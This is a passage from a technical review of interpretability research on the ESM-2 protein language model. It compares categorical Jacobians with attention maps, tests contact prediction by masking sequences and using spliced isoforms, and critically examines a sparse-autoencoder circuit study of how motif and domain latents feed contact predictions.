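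### Comparison with averaged attention maps

Thorstenson mainly wanted to know whether all these substitutions are necessary, given that the average of a few attention maps also predicts contacts. The table compares the two methods on the 200 proteins. Times are medians per protein on the same type of graphics processor.

| ESM-2 model | P@L/2, categorical Jacobian | P@L/2, average of ten heads | Seconds, Jacobian | Seconds, ten heads |
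|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.234 | 0.211 | not timed | not timed |
| 35 million | 0.473 | 0.483 | 4.7 | 0.032 |
| 150 million | 0.655 | 0.667 | 12.5 | 0.046 |
| 650 million | 0.733 | 0.762 | 30.1 | 0.050 |
| 3 billion | 0.742 | 0.790 | 87.3 | 0.054 |

Averaging ten attention heads was more accurate than the Jacobian for every model except the smallest, in which one head dominates. Averaging only three heads in that model raises the score to 0.275, which is also higher than the Jacobian's score. Averaging is about 150 times faster than the Jacobian for the 35-million-parameter model and about 1,600 times faster for the largest. The difference in speed is smaller than the difference in the number of passes because the processor handles dozens of substituted sequences at once.

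Averaging has one advantage in this comparison, because Thorstenson chose the heads with the help of ten proteins of known structure and the Jacobian uses none. On the 29 harder proteins, the better of the two averages that used no labels scored 0.303, below the Jacobian's 0.369.

Averaging attention heads is also better mainly for the highest-ranked pairs. Over the whole map, substitutions separate contacts from other pairs at least as well as attention does. On 40 proteins, Thorstenson measured the gap between the mean score of contacts and the mean score of other pairs, in units of their standard deviation. The gap was 1.24 for the averaged heads, 1.27 for the Jacobian and 1.35 for the version that uses the last layer's vectors.

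### Whether both methods read the same signal

Thorstenson concludes that the substitutions reconstruct information that the attention maps already contain. One reason is that the two methods' lists share many pairs, with a Jaccard index (the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of about 0.59. For a protein of 300 residues, each list has 150 pairs, and about 111 are on both. Even the two versions of the Jacobian, which come from the same substitutions, have an index of 0.73, or about 127 shared pairs.

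The other reason is that combining the methods doesn't help. Thorstenson put both sets of scores on a common scale and added them. The sum was no more accurate than the averaged heads in any of three tests, and it was slightly worse for the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. If the Jacobian contained a lot of contact information that these heads lack, one would expect the sum to be more accurate.

Neither result settles whether the two methods use the same parts of the network. Some contacts leave much stronger evolutionary correlations than others, and any good method will rank those first, so two methods could agree on most pairs even if they used separate parts. It would help to know how much each list overlaps with that of a Potts model, which shares no components with ESM-2. The failure to improve is also weak evidence, because Thorstenson tried only one way of combining the scores, and adding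 a less accurate predictor with equal weight can cancel out any new information it adds.

Only attention moves information between positions, so any effect of position i on position j in the Jacobian must pass through attention heads. But it could pass through heads other than the ten with the best contact maps, or travel from i to j through a third position. Removing the output of those ten heads and recalculating the Jacobian would test whether the attention maps and the Jacobian reflect the same signal. If they do, the entries for touching residues should shrink much more than when ten other heads from the same layers are removed.

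Thorstenson ran a related experiment on whole layers of the 650-million-parameter model, replacing the residual stream at every position with an average taken from other proteins and then recalculating the Jacobian. Precision fell from 0.733 to 0.680 with the replacement in the last layer, and to 0.605 with it in layer 16, about halfway through. Thorstenson takes this as evidence that the network builds up contact information gradually. But replacing the entire residual stream at every position would erase all trace of the sequence, so no substitution could affect the output and precision should have dropped to about chance. The experiment must have replaced less than described, so it can't show where the contact information arises or whether the ten heads carry it.

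## Masking residues and testing spliced proteins

The categorical Jacobian shows that ESM-2's prediction for a residue depends on residues that are far away in the sequence but touch it in the fold. It doesn't show how much of the surrounding sequence the model needs for this. ESM-2 might have to recognise the whole protein first, or only two short stretches of chain that usually occur together. Zhang and colleagues investigated this by giving structure predictors proteins with a piece missing, and by masking most of a sequence and revealing it a little at a time.

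### Three hypotheses

ESM-2 predicts contacts better for proteins with many relatives in its training data. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence against the physics hypothesis, which is that ESM-2 has learned how amino acids attract and repel each other and in effect folds the chain. The forces within a chain don't depend on how many similar chains exist, so under this hypothesis the number of relatives shouldn't affect accuracy. The trend rules out a model that relies on physics alone, but not one that combines some physics with memorised families.

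The family hypothesis is that ESM-2 stores a separate set of couplings for each protein family, much like a library of Potts models. It would identify the family from the sequence and then apply that family's couplings. Which residues are visible should then matter little, as long as enough are visible to identify the family.

The motif-pair hypothesis is that ESM-2 stores couplings for pairs of short stretches, or motifs, that touch each other in folded proteins. Several families could share the same pair. The residues around the two stretches should then matter much more than residues elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues express the idea roughly as

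P(contact between a and b | residues a − s to a + s, residues b − s to b + s),

where a and b are two positions and s is the number of neighbours needed on each side, which varies from motif to motif. They add that the couplings also depend on how far apart the two motifs are in the chain.

### Proteins with a piece missing

Cells can make several versions of a protein, called isoforms, from one gene. In alternative splicing, they cut up the gene's RNA copy and join the pieces in different combinations. Some isoforms lack part of a domain, a section of chain that normally folds as a unit. Without that part, the rest of the domain often can't fold properly. In these cases, a predictor that had learned the physics of folding should predict an unfolded chain or a different shape.

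Zhang and colleagues collected 18 such isoforms from earlier studies and predicted their structures with three programs. ESMFold and OmegaFold build on protein language models, while AlphaFold2 uses an alignment. All three generally predicted that the remaining residues would keep the positions they have in the complete protein.

One example is an isoform of human myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The isoform lacks two of the protein's helices, A and B. The researchers superimposed each predicted structure on that of the complete protein and calculated the root-mean-square distance between matching Cα atoms. The distance was 0.49 ångströms for AlphaFold2, 1.01 for OmegaFold and 0.81 for ESMFold. Neighbouring Cα atoms in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart, so the predictions nearly coincide with the corresponding part of normal myoglobin.

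This shape is improbable because it leaves a cleft where helices A and B would be. The cleft is lined with hydrophobic residues, which avoid water and are normally buried inside a protein. Exposed patches of them tend to make proteins clump together. Across the 18 isoforms, a score for this tendency was generally higher in the predicted structure than in the same part of the complete protein. The programs assigned fairly high confidence to most of these predictions.

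Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the real structures of these isoforms. This matters because other myoglobin fragments can fold. In *Cloning, overexpression and characterization of micro‐myoglobin, a minimal heme‐binding fragment*, Grandori, Schwarzinger and Müller (2000) made a fragment of sperm whale myoglobin containing residues 29 to 105. It was almost unfolded on its own but folded when it bound heme, the iron-containing molecule that myoglobin normally holds. A longer fragment, residues 32 to 129, kept more structure without heme, although it lacks helix A and most of helix B. Neither fragment is the same as the human isoform, but the results make it harder to assume that the isoform can't fold.

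Few isoforms have known structures to check predictions against. In *Predicting the structural impact of human alternative splicing*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found only 11 proteins with experimental structures of two isoforms that include the spliced region, and nine of these were suitable for comparison. AlphaFold2 was about as accurate for the alternative isoforms as for the standard ones, but its training data probably included these structures. The nine are also a biased sample, because researchers determined their structures from crystals, and an isoform that doesn't fold is unlikely to crystallize.

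Even if the predictions are wrong, the error may not come from the language model. ESMFold's folding module was trained on experimental structures, nearly all of folded proteins, so it may produce a compact shape regardless of ESM-2's output. AlphaFold2, which doesn't use a protein language model, made the same error. Comparing ESM-2's own contact maps for an isoform and the complete protein would be a more direct test. The isoforms also can't distinguish the family hypothesis from the motif-pair hypothesis, since both predict that the remaining residues keep their usual contacts.

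### Revealing a masked protein step by step

To separate these two hypotheses, Zhang and colleagues measured which residues ESM-2 needs to see before it predicts a contact. They used the contact regression because the Jacobian would have been too slow for so many inputs. The experiment works like this:

1. Run the complete sequence through ESM-2 and store the predicted contact map.
2. Choose two segments of 11 residues with extensive contacts between them on that map. The probabilities of the 121 pairs must add up to more than 10.
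3. Mask everything outside the two segments, including the markers that show where the protein starts and ends.
4. Unmask the residues just outside the two segments, adding one residue to each flank at a time, and predict the contact map again after each addition.
5. For comparison, start again from step 3 and unmask the same number of residues at random positions. In a second control, choose the random positions only from those more than 30 residues away from the segments.

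For example, if the segments are residues 100 to 110 and 180 to 190, flanks of 14 residues add 86 to 99 and 191 to 204. The residues between the segments stay masked throughout.

The score compares the new contact map with the original one:

recovery = Σ aᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢⱼ²,

where aᵢⱼ is the contact probability of a pair when the full sequence is visible, bᵢⱼ is its probability when part of the sequence is masked, and both sums run over the pairs between the two segments. If every probability falls to half its original value, recovery is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues counted a segment pair as recovered when its score was above 0.5.

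This threshold is fairly lenient. For example, if masking changes the probabilities of three residue pairs from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, recovery is 0.90/1.46, or 0.62, although one of the two likely contacts has disappeared. The formula also barely penalises new false contacts, because a pair with an original probability near zero adds almost nothing to either sum.

The segment pairs came from the 1,431 proteins used to test the Jacobian, with at most three pairs from each protein. In the first group, the centres of the two segments were 15 residues apart. In the other two groups, the segments were the middles of helices or strands, and their centres were at least 50 residues apart. The table's last column gives the number of residues that had to be visible in each flank for half of the pairs in the group to recover.

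| Distance between centres | Segment pairs tested | Pairs that recovered | Flank length for half the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 residues | 4,022 | 3,264 (81%) | about 16 |
| 50 to 100 residues | 1,273 | 1,027 (81%) | about 22 |
| More than 100 residues | 304 | 170 (56%) | about 30 |

The segments and two flanks of 16 residues make up 54 visible residues. All the proteins have at least 200 residues, so ESM-2 can often predict these contacts with about three-quarters of the protein hidden. It needs more context when the segments are further apart, and nearly half of the most distant pairs never recovered.

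Revealing the flanks was about 3 times as effective as revealing random residues for the closest segments, and about 2.5 times as effective for the more distant ones. Presumably, random unmasking needed that many times as many residues to recover the same share of pairs. This result fits the motif-pair hypothesis, which predicts that residues next to a contact are much more useful than scattered ones.

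Strands needed less context than helices. Zhang and colleagues point out that strands usually contain fewer residues, so a short flank covers more of the strand.

### Sudden recovery

In many cases the contacts returned abruptly as the flanks grew. SusD, a starch-binding protein from a human gut bacterium, has two touching helices centred on residues 225 and 421. ESM-2 predicted no contact between them with 13 residues visible in each flank, but with 14 it predicted the contact as fully as it did from the complete sequence.

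Zhang and colleagues define a jump as a rise in recovery of more than 0.5 when one residue is added to each flank. Among segment pairs that recovered, jumps occurred in 82 per cent of the closest pairs, 76 per cent of those 50 to 100 residues apart, and 64 per cent of those more than 100 apart. If pairs that never recovered are included, the shares fall to about 67, 61 and 36 per cent, so most of the pairs in the most distant group had no jump.

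The researchers then looked for the smallest context that produced each jump, allowing the two flanks to differ in length. They left out a few cases in which recovery kept fluctuating after the jump. Ninety per cent of the jumps needed no more than 85 to 94 visible residues in total, depending on the distance between the segments.

A jump in contact probability suggests that ESM-2 recognises a pattern once enough of it is visible. But part of the jump may come from the contact regression, which passes a weighted sum of attention values through a logistic curve. If that sum rises from −2 to 2, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88, so a moderate change in the attention maps can look abrupt. Measuring the weighted sums directly would show how abrupt the change is inside ESM-2.

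### Whether masking distorts the result

If only 54 of a protein's 300 residues are visible, 82 per cent are masked, far more than in training. ESM-2 may therefore need a different amount of context here than it normally uses.

The amount of context needed depends on whether the start and end markers are masked. In a January 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues reported that half the pairs recovered with flanks of 30 residues for segments 50 to 100 apart and 40 residues for those further apart, compared with 22 and 30 in the published paper. The helices in SusD needed flanks of about 60 residues in the preprint and 14 in the published paper. Zhang and colleagues also reported in the preprint that masking the two markers reduced the context needed, and they masked both throughout the published experiments. The markers indicate that a sequence is a complete protein rather than a cropped piece,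 which may be why masking them helps when most of the protein is hidden.

The markers therefore probably cause much of the difference in SusD. The start marker is more than 200 residues away from both helices, so it can't be part of a motif around either of them. The flank length thus measures how much context ESM-2 needs under particular conditions, not the size of a stored motif.

In another experiment in their preprint, Zhang and colleagues removed the hidden residues instead of masking them. ESM-2 encodes each residue's position by rotating its query and key vectors by an angle that depends on its number in the chain. The researchers changed the code so that the remaining residues kept their original numbers, which preserved the distance between the segments. Performance fell by only 10 per cent.

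Masking could mislead because ESM-2 might use the masked positions to fill in the missing residues, or even the whole fold, before predicting the contact. It can't do this when those positions are removed, yet it still predicts most of the contacts. Masked sequences and sequences with gaps in their numbering are both unlike the training data, but in different ways, so the agreement between the two methods makes the result more convincing.

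Both methods revealed residues only on the outer sides of the segments. Residues on the inner sides might have been more useful, and Zhang and colleagues note that the smallest sufficient context may be smaller than they reported. This matters most for distant segments, which have dozens of hidden residues between them, whereas the closest have only four.

### How many couplings ESM-2 could store

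Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many parameters a model would need to store the couplings of every known protein family. They assumed 20,000 families with an average length of 256 residues. A protein of that length has 256 × 255/2 = 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair has 20 × 20 = 400 couplings. Storing all of them would take

20,000 × 32,640 × 400 = 261 billion parameters.

The largest ESM-2 has 15 billion parameters, so it can't hold a full Potts model for every family with one parameter per coupling. Most pairs of positions don't touch, however. If each residue has four contacts, two with its neighbours in the chain and two long-range ones, the calculation becomes

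20,000 × 256 × 4 × 400 = 8.2 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues write out this product but give its value as 4 billion. That is correct if each contact is counted once. The product counts each contact twice, since the contact between positions 21 and 55, for example, is among the four at both positions. They note that 4 billion is close to the 3 billion parameters at which ESM-2's improvement starts to level off. For comparison, storing only the frequency of each amino acid at every position would take about 100 million parameters.

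The calculation gives every family its own couplings, so the match with ESM-2's size shows only that the model could store contacts family by family if it ignored the residue pairs that don't touch. The match doesn't favour motif pairs over families. Sharing motif pairs between families would need fewer parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe this sharing as a clear way to compress the information, with the drawback that the model would miss differences within a family, such as proteins with more than one stable shape.

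The calculation also assumes that each coupling needs its own parameter. The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 has less than a sixth of the calculated 4 billion parameters, yet its contact precision is only slightly below the largest model's. It either leaves out many couplings or stores them more compactly. It could store them compactly by using one table of amino acid preferences for many contacts, as factored attention does. This would work whether the model recognises families or motifs.

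### Recognising a motif or a family

The main objection to the motif-pair hypothesis is that the flanks may be enough to identify the family. Zhang and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, because an unbroken stretch of sequence might help ESM-2 match the whole protein. They are more confident that the model can predict a contact without the full sequence.

Comparing flanks with randomly unmasked residues can't rule out that a model identifies the protein's family, because random unmasking breaks up the local patterns it might use to do so. If a third of the residues are visible at random, the chance that a given run of five is fully visible is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4 per cent. A model that recognised families from short runs of residues would therefore also do better with flanks than with scattered residues. In the circuit that Nainani and colleagues found for two proteins, components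 that detect short motifs activate others that respond to particular domains, which suggests that a model may recognise families this way.

In some cases ESM-2 also predicted contacts in parts of the protein that were still masked. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that some learned motifs are larger than the context needed to recognise them. But a model that had identified the protein's family could also predict these contacts, so the result fits the family hypothesis at least as well.

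ESM-2 doesn't need an exact match to whatever it recognises. When Batra and Keluskar exchanged chemically similar amino acids throughout ubiquitin, ESM-2 still predicted most of the same top contacts for one sequence that differed from the original at 64 of 76 positions. A stored motif or family would therefore have to specify chemical types of amino acid, at least for some proteins.

A better control would unmask unbroken stretches of the same length elsewhere in the protein, far from both segments. If ESM-2 only has to identify the family, these should often restore the contacts just as well as the flanks do. If it has to recognise the two motifs, they should help very little. Researchers could also place the two segments and their flanks in a protein from an unrelated family, keeping the same distance between them. If the motif-pair hypothesis is right, ESM-2 would still predict the contact.

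## Tracing a contact prediction circuit inside ESM-2

Unmasking one more residue on each flank can be enough for ESM-2 to predict a contact that it missed before. To find what changes inside the 650-million-parameter model, Nainani and colleagues copied parts of the failing run into the successful one and measured whether the contact disappeared again. Biologists can learn from this only if the copied parts are interpretable, and single neurons seldom are, because each usually responds to several unrelated things. Nainani and colleagues therefore intervened on the latents of sparse autoencoders.

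### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

At each position, this model's residual stream is a vector of 1,280 numbers. Proteins probably have far more than 1,280 features worth representing. A common explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated features is that the network stores each feature as its own combination of numbers, so many features share the same neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to separate these features.

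Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained the SAEs that the circuit study uses. Each one turns a vector x into 4,096 latents, z, and then back into an approximation of x:

z = TopK( W₁(x − b) )

x̂ = W₂z + b

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and b is a learned vector. TopK keeps the 64 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂.

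Suppose an SAE had six latents and kept two. If W₁(x − b) were 0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.1, TopK would keep 3.1 and 1.4. The reconstruction would then be b, plus 3.1 times the second column of W₂, plus 1.4 times the fourth. Each latent corresponds to a fixed direction in the residual stream, and its activation is the amount of that direction present at a position. Since only 1.6 per cent of the real SAE's latents can be active at once, training favours latents that represent something fairly specific.

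The training data were a million protein sequences from UniRef50, a public database. SAEs are available for eight of the model's 33 layers (every fourth layer from 4 to 32), and each reads the residual stream at the end of its layer.

### What the latents encode

To interpret a latent, Adams and colleagues looked at the proteins that activate it most. Many latents match features a biologist would recognise, such as helices, strands, short conserved motifs, entire domains and bonds between cysteines. Others are oddly narrow. For example, there are several latents for helices, including one for the start of a helix and one for helices buried inside the protein.

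Many latents are each specific to one protein family. Adams and colleagues counted a latent as family-specific if its activation predicted membership of a family with an F1 score above 0.7. One such latent is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of enzymes, but barely active on similar helices elsewhere. Family-specific latents are most common in the early to middle layers and become rarer towards the final layers.

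SAEs with fewer active latents, or with more latents in total, had more family-specific latents. ESM-2's activations clearly contain information about protein families, but the division into general and family-specific latents depends partly on these settings.

Early layers contain simpler information. When Adams and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise helices from the latents of layer 4, it relied most on a latent for proline, an amino acid that often sits at the ends of helices. They found no general helix latent that early.

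They also raised the activation of one family-specific latent and had ESM-2 predict a new sequence. The sequence changed least at the positions that are evolutionarily conserved in that family. This shows that the latent can affect the model's output, but here the model predicted amino acids, not contacts.

### Measuring the effect of one latent

Nainani and colleagues call the input with low contact recovery "corrupted" and the one with high recovery "clean". For MetXA, the clean input also includes an isoleucine at position 133 and a phenylalanine at position 363, which raise recovery, written m below, from 0.02 to 0.58. For TOP2, the four extra residues raise it from 0.06 to 0.86.

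They intervened on latent–token pairs, each of which is one latent at one position. With eight layers, 4,096 latents and about 400 positions, a protein has about 13 million pairs. The indirect effect of a pair a is

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to its corrupted value) − m(clean input).

If patching one pair lowers MetXA's recovery from 0.58 to 0.55, that pair has an indirect effect of −0.03.

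Measuring every effect exactly would take 13 million runs per protein, so Nainani and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. The simpler estimate, attribution patching, is

IE(a) ≈ (a in the corrupted run − a in the clean run) × slope,

where the slope is how fast m changes with a in the clean run. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all pairs at once.

This estimate fails where the response is flat. Suppose recovery equals a latent's activation up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Patching the latent lowers recovery from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Integrated gradients, the other method they used, averages the slope at ten points between the two activations. If the points run from 0.15 to 2.85 in equal steps, the slope is 1 at three of them and 0 at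 the other seven. Multiplying the average slope by the change in activation gives 0.3 × (−3) = −0.9, close to the true effect of −1. Flat stretches are likely in a behaviour that switches on suddenly, so the extra computation is worthwhile here.

The estimates only rank the pairs. To find the circuit, Nainani and colleagues then ran the model itself:

1. Take the K pairs with the largest estimated effects.
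2. Run the clean input, let the model compute those K pairs as usual, and set all other pairs to their corrupted values.
3. Increase K until recovery reaches 70 per cent of its clean value, which is about 0.41 for MetXA and 0.60 for TOP2.

### The size of the circuits

MetXA needed 2,401 pairs and TOP2 needed 1,801. Nainani and colleagues calculate that these are 0.022 and 0.015 per cent of the total, and describe the circuit as three orders of magnitude smaller than the full network.

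These percentages make the circuits look smaller than they are, because nearly all of the 13 million pairs are inactive. At most 64 latents can be active at each position, so a run has about 8 × 400 × 64 = 205,000 active pairs. The number of pairs in the circuits is roughly 1 per cent of that, about 50 times the published percentage.

The pairs outside the circuit keep their corrupted values instead of being set to zero, so anything that both runs compute in the same way is still present. The 2,401 pairs in the circuit are enough to turn MetXA's failing run into a reasonably successful one, but they wouldn't be enough to predict the contact on their own.

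### Motifs in layer 4, domains in later layers

Thousands of pairs are too many to interpret by hand, so Nainani and colleagues also searched each layer separately for the smallest set of pairs that kept recovery above the threshold while the other layers ran normally. They then labelled each pair, where they could, using the 20 proteins that most activate its latent and how its activation differed between the two inputs.

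An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so the study adds the missing part, x − x̂, back in to keep the model behaving normally. This error term can also carry part of the signal. To measure how much, Nainani and colleagues set all of a layer's latents to their corrupted values and left only the error term intact. They then calculated what share of the gap between the resulting recovery and the threshold disappears when the labelled pairs are removed (last column of the table).

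| Protein and layer | Recovery from error term alone | Pairs needed | Pairs labelled | Labels | Loss without labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA, 4 | 0.027 | 30 | 10 | Motifs | 35% |
| MetXA, 8 | 0.255 | 11 | 5 | Domains | 47% |
| MetXA, 12 | 0.156 | 50 | 8 | Domains | 38% |
| TOP2, 4 | 0.33 | 29 | 13 | Motifs | 19% |
| TOP2, 8 | 0.59 | Not analysed | – | – | – |
| TOP2, 12 | 0.096 | 18 | 5 | Domains | 31% |
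| TOP2, 16 | 0.11 | 25 | 6 | Domains | 16% |

The labelled latents in layer 4 are motif detectors, though most of their motifs are very simple. Nine of the ten for MetXA detect a single amino acid at a fixed distance, such as a phenylalanine three places away. The tenth detects an aspartate and a glycine with any two residues between them.

Half of MetXA's motif detectors respond to a residue visible only in the clean input. The other half respond to residues visible in both inputs, and their activations differ by 0.13 or less between the two runs. Removing this second half still loses 13 per cent of the gap, compared with 23 per cent for the first. Nainani and colleagues don't explain why such small differences matter.

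In layers 8 to 16, the labelled latents are domain detectors, each most active on proteins with a particular domain. MetXA has the alpha/beta-hydrolase (AB-hydrolase) fold, which many enzymes share. Some of the detectors match that fold, but most match domains that MetXA doesn't have, such as transketolase, aldolase and a domain that binds the molecules FAD and NAD. Removing the non-matching detectors causes a larger loss than removing the matching ones (38 per cent of the gap against 10 per cent in layer 8, and 29 against 8 in layer 12).

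Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model compares related folds with each other. Part of the difference arises because ten of the 13 labelled pairs in these two layers are in the non-matching group. The effects per pair are similar. The pattern is reversed in TOP2, which has an ATPase domain. Removing the three matching pairs in layer 12 loses 25 per cent of the gap, and removing the other two loses 2 per cent.

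### From one isoleucine to a hydrolase latent

One path through MetXA's circuit begins at the isoleucine at position 133. Unmasking it activates latent 3788 of layer 4 at position 131. This latent is also active two positions before an isoleucine in other proteins. Position 131 is masked in both inputs because 133 is the outermost visible residue on that side, so the signal at 131 must have come from the isoleucine through attention in the first four layers.

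Eight layers later, latent 2112, which is most active on proteins with the AB-hydrolase fold, also becomes more active in the clean run. To test whether the isoleucine latent contributes to this, Nainani and colleagues used path patching:

1. Run the clean input with the isoleucine latent set to its corrupted value, and record the activation of the hydrolase latent.
2. Run the clean input again with the isoleucine latent intact, and set only the hydrolase latent to the recorded activation.
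3. Measure how much contact recovery changes.

Path patching measures only the part of the isoleucine latent's effect that passes through the hydrolase latent, whereas ordinary patching would measure its effect along all paths.

The link ranks 152nd of the 1,580 tested in MetXA. A stronger route runs from the phenylalanine detector to the transketolase latent in layer 8 (rank 19), and then to the same hydrolase latent (rank 67). The link from layer 8's own hydrolase latent ranks only 168th. The strongest labelled evidence for MetXA's real fold therefore comes through the transketolase latent, which is named after a different fold.

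In MetXA, the top 316 links account for about three-quarters of the total effect. Of these links, 28 connect two labelled latents. Sixteen of those run from a motif detector to a domain detector, and the other 12 run between domain detectors. In TOP2, 39 of the top 244 links connect two labelled latents, and 30 of those run from a motif detector to a domain detector.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that motif detectors gate domain detectors. The links show that motif latents influence domain latents and, through them, the predicted contacts. Gating is a stronger claim, because it implies that the domain latent stays off without the motif. The study ranks links by the absolute change in contact recovery and doesn't report how much each domain latent's activation falls. Four motif detectors, each specifying one amino acid, feed directly into the hydrolase latent. If that latent adds up weak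 evidence from several motifs, that would explain the links at least as well as gating.

### Checks on the labels

Labels based on 20 proteins can be wrong, so Nainani and colleagues tested the labels on larger samples. For the motif detectors, they drew 10,000 random proteins from the reviewed part of UniProt, a protein database. They took the 100 proteins that activated each latent most, aligned them at the residue where the latent was most active, and measured how conserved each neighbouring position was. Conservation ranges from 0 bits, when all twenty amino acids are equally common, to 4.3 bits, when every protein has the same one.

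All the motif detectors passed, with the expected amino acid supplying more than half of the information at its position. The test also revealed motifs for latents the researchers had left unlabelled. In total, 15 of MetXA's 24 different layer-4 latents and 17 of TOP2's 23 have a motif, so layer 4 is better understood than the table suggests. However, the 100 strongest responses out of 10,000 proteins show only what activates a latent most strongly. The latent may also respond to other things at the weaker activations typical of most proteins.

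For the domain detectors, they used the whole reviewed database of about 574,000 proteins. They compared proteins that have a given domain with proteins of similar length that lack it, scoring each protein by the latent's mean activation over its most active 1 per cent of residues. From these scores they calculated an AUROC, the chance that a random protein with the domain scores higher than a random one without it.

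Of the 23 latents they tested, 18 had an AUROC of at least 0.95, according to the abstract. The main text gives 7 of 10 for MetXA and 10 of 13 for TOP2, for a total of 17, but the detailed results list 11 for TOP2, so 18 is correct. The hydrolase latent in layer 12 had an AUROC of 0.994.

Some important latents have weaker labels. The transketolase latent, which has the strongest labelled links in MetXA, scored 0.92. One of the ATPase latents that receive strong links in TOP2 scored only 0.79.

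A latent with a high AUROC can also be active on many proteins that lack its domain. Suppose that one protein in 200 has the domain, and that 95 per cent of those proteins exceed some activation threshold, but so do 2 per cent of the others. In a sample of 1,000 proteins, about 5 with the domain and 20 without it would exceed the threshold. Four-fifths of these would lack the domain, even though the AUROC could easily be above 0.98.

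### Signals outside the labelled latents

The labels cover 23 of the 91 pairs in MetXA's three layers and 24 of the 72 in TOP2's. Removing all the labelled pairs leaves more than half of the gap in every layer. People have therefore identified motifs and domains in only part of the circuit, and the remaining pairs may do something different.

The error terms are a more serious problem, because they carry signal that no latent expresses. Everything that passes from the first eight layers to the later ones has to go through the residual stream at layer 8, either in the latents or in the error term. In TOP2, the error term alone gives a recovery of 0.59. The whole jump is from 0.06 to 0.86, so the error term can transmit

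(0.59 − 0.06) / (0.86 − 0.06) = 66 per cent

of it. The same calculation gives 42 per cent for layer 8 of MetXA and 34 per cent for layer 4 of TOP2.

Nainani and colleagues left layer 8 of TOP2 out of their analysis because the error term already met the threshold there. (They write that 0.59 is above the threshold, although 70 per cent of 0.86 is 0.60.) But layer 8 lies between TOP2's motif detectors in layer 4 and its domain detectors in layer 12, so the SAE may fail to capture much of the information that passes between them. Better SAEs might represent this information as interpretable latents, which could support or change the account of motifs and domains.

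The conclusions also rest on only two proteins, which Nainani and colleagues picked from a set of 266 because their contacts return suddenly.

### From single residues to a pair

Even a complete list of latents wouldn't explain the last step of the prediction, because each latent belongs to one position and a contact is a relation between two. The contact regression takes attention weights as input, so some attention head has to combine information from both segments and give the pair of positions a large weight. The study doesn't identify the heads that do this.

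Many layers also separate the labelled latents from the contact map. The labels stop at layer 12 for MetXA and layer 16 for TOP2. In the same model, Thorstenson found that eight of the ten heads with the best contact maps are in layers 28 to 32, and the other two are in layers 26 and 27. At least ten layers of attention and feed-forward networks therefore have no explanation in terms of motifs or domains.

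The SAEs would allow a more direct analysis of this step. An attention head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream. If the residual stream is a sum of latents, the head's score for a pair of positions is approximately

score(i, j) ≈ Σ zₐ(i) z_b(j) C(a, b), summed over all pairs of latents a and b.

Here zₐ(i) is the activation of latent a at position i, and C(a, b) is the dot product of latent a's query and latent b's key. This ignores the SAE's error, the constant terms, the scaling of the vectors before attention, and how ESM-2 encodes the distance between positions.

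The table C works like the couplings in a Potts model, but with latents in place of amino acids. With 64 active latents at each position, a score has at most 4,096 terms, one for each pair of latents, and a researcher could check which terms are large for residues in contact. If a few pairs made up most of the score, the researcher could identify which feature of the first segment ESM-2 matches with which feature of the second.

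### Whether domain detectors mean family recognition

The domain label records which proteins activate a latent, not how much of the protein the latent depends on. The domain detectors may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem for the family hypothesis, in which ESM-2 identifies a protein's family and then applies the couplings it has stored for that family. Adams and colleagues, for example, describe a beta-lactamase latent that is specific to a family but active on a single helix. If a touching segment occurs in only one family, a latent for that segment would pass the domain test as easily as a latent for the whole family. Nainani and colleagues plan to examine whether some domain detectors represent short motifs.

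In MetXA, most of the labelled domain detectors matter at residue 181, in the middle of the first segment, or at residue 315, in the second. The motif-pair hypothesis, that the model stores couplings between short stretches, predicts this pattern. The family hypothesis could also explain it, because the recovery score covers only contacts between these two segments, and a family signal at any other position would count only if it affected those contacts.

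The latents named after other domains are harder to reconcile with a strict version of the family hypothesis. A model that had identified MetXA as a hydrolase should not need latents that indicate a different family. However, several of these other domains alternate strands with helices, as the AB-hydrolase fold does. Latents for a strand next to a helix could be useful in all of them, as one would expect if families share motifs. TOP2 supports this reading less, because its circuit depends mostly on latents for its own domain.

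The two proteins' circuits overlap most clearly in layer 4, where they share three latents even though the proteins are unrelated enzymes. None of the labelled domain detectors appear in both circuits.

One could distinguish the two hypotheses by removing the hydrolase latents at every position of the complete MetXA sequence and measuring all its contacts. If the latents identify the family, contacts should weaken throughout the protein. If they represent one motif, mostly the contacts of that segment should weaken.

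### How the signal changes with depth

Based on the circuit, ESM-2 seems to represent single amino acids in layer 4, then larger patterns in layers 8 to 16 and contact maps after layer 25. Thorstenson's experiment, which replaced the residual stream with an average, appears consistent with this order, because earlier replacements lowered the categorical Jacobian's precision more. Precision was 0.680 when the replacement was at layer 32, 0.670 at layer 28, 0.659 at layer 24 and 0.605 at layer 16.

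These scores are too high for a complete replacement, and a second version of the experiment, in which Thorstenson repeated the replacement at every later layer, adds to the doubt. If each replacement were complete, the last one would erase the effects of the earlier ones, and precision would be the same wherever the series started. But precision varied as described above, and at layer 16 it was practically the same as with a single replacement. The experiment also didn't cover the layers before 16, which contain most of the labelled latents.

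Activation patching could answer the question without SAEs. A researcher could copy the entire residual stream from the corrupted run into the clean one, at one layer and a few positions at a time. If patching the flanks destroys the predicted contact only in early layers, and patching the segments destroys it only in later ones, then the information reaches the segments at the layer where the two effects cross over. Because this method replaces whole vectors, it leaves no error term.

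### Cross-layer transcoders

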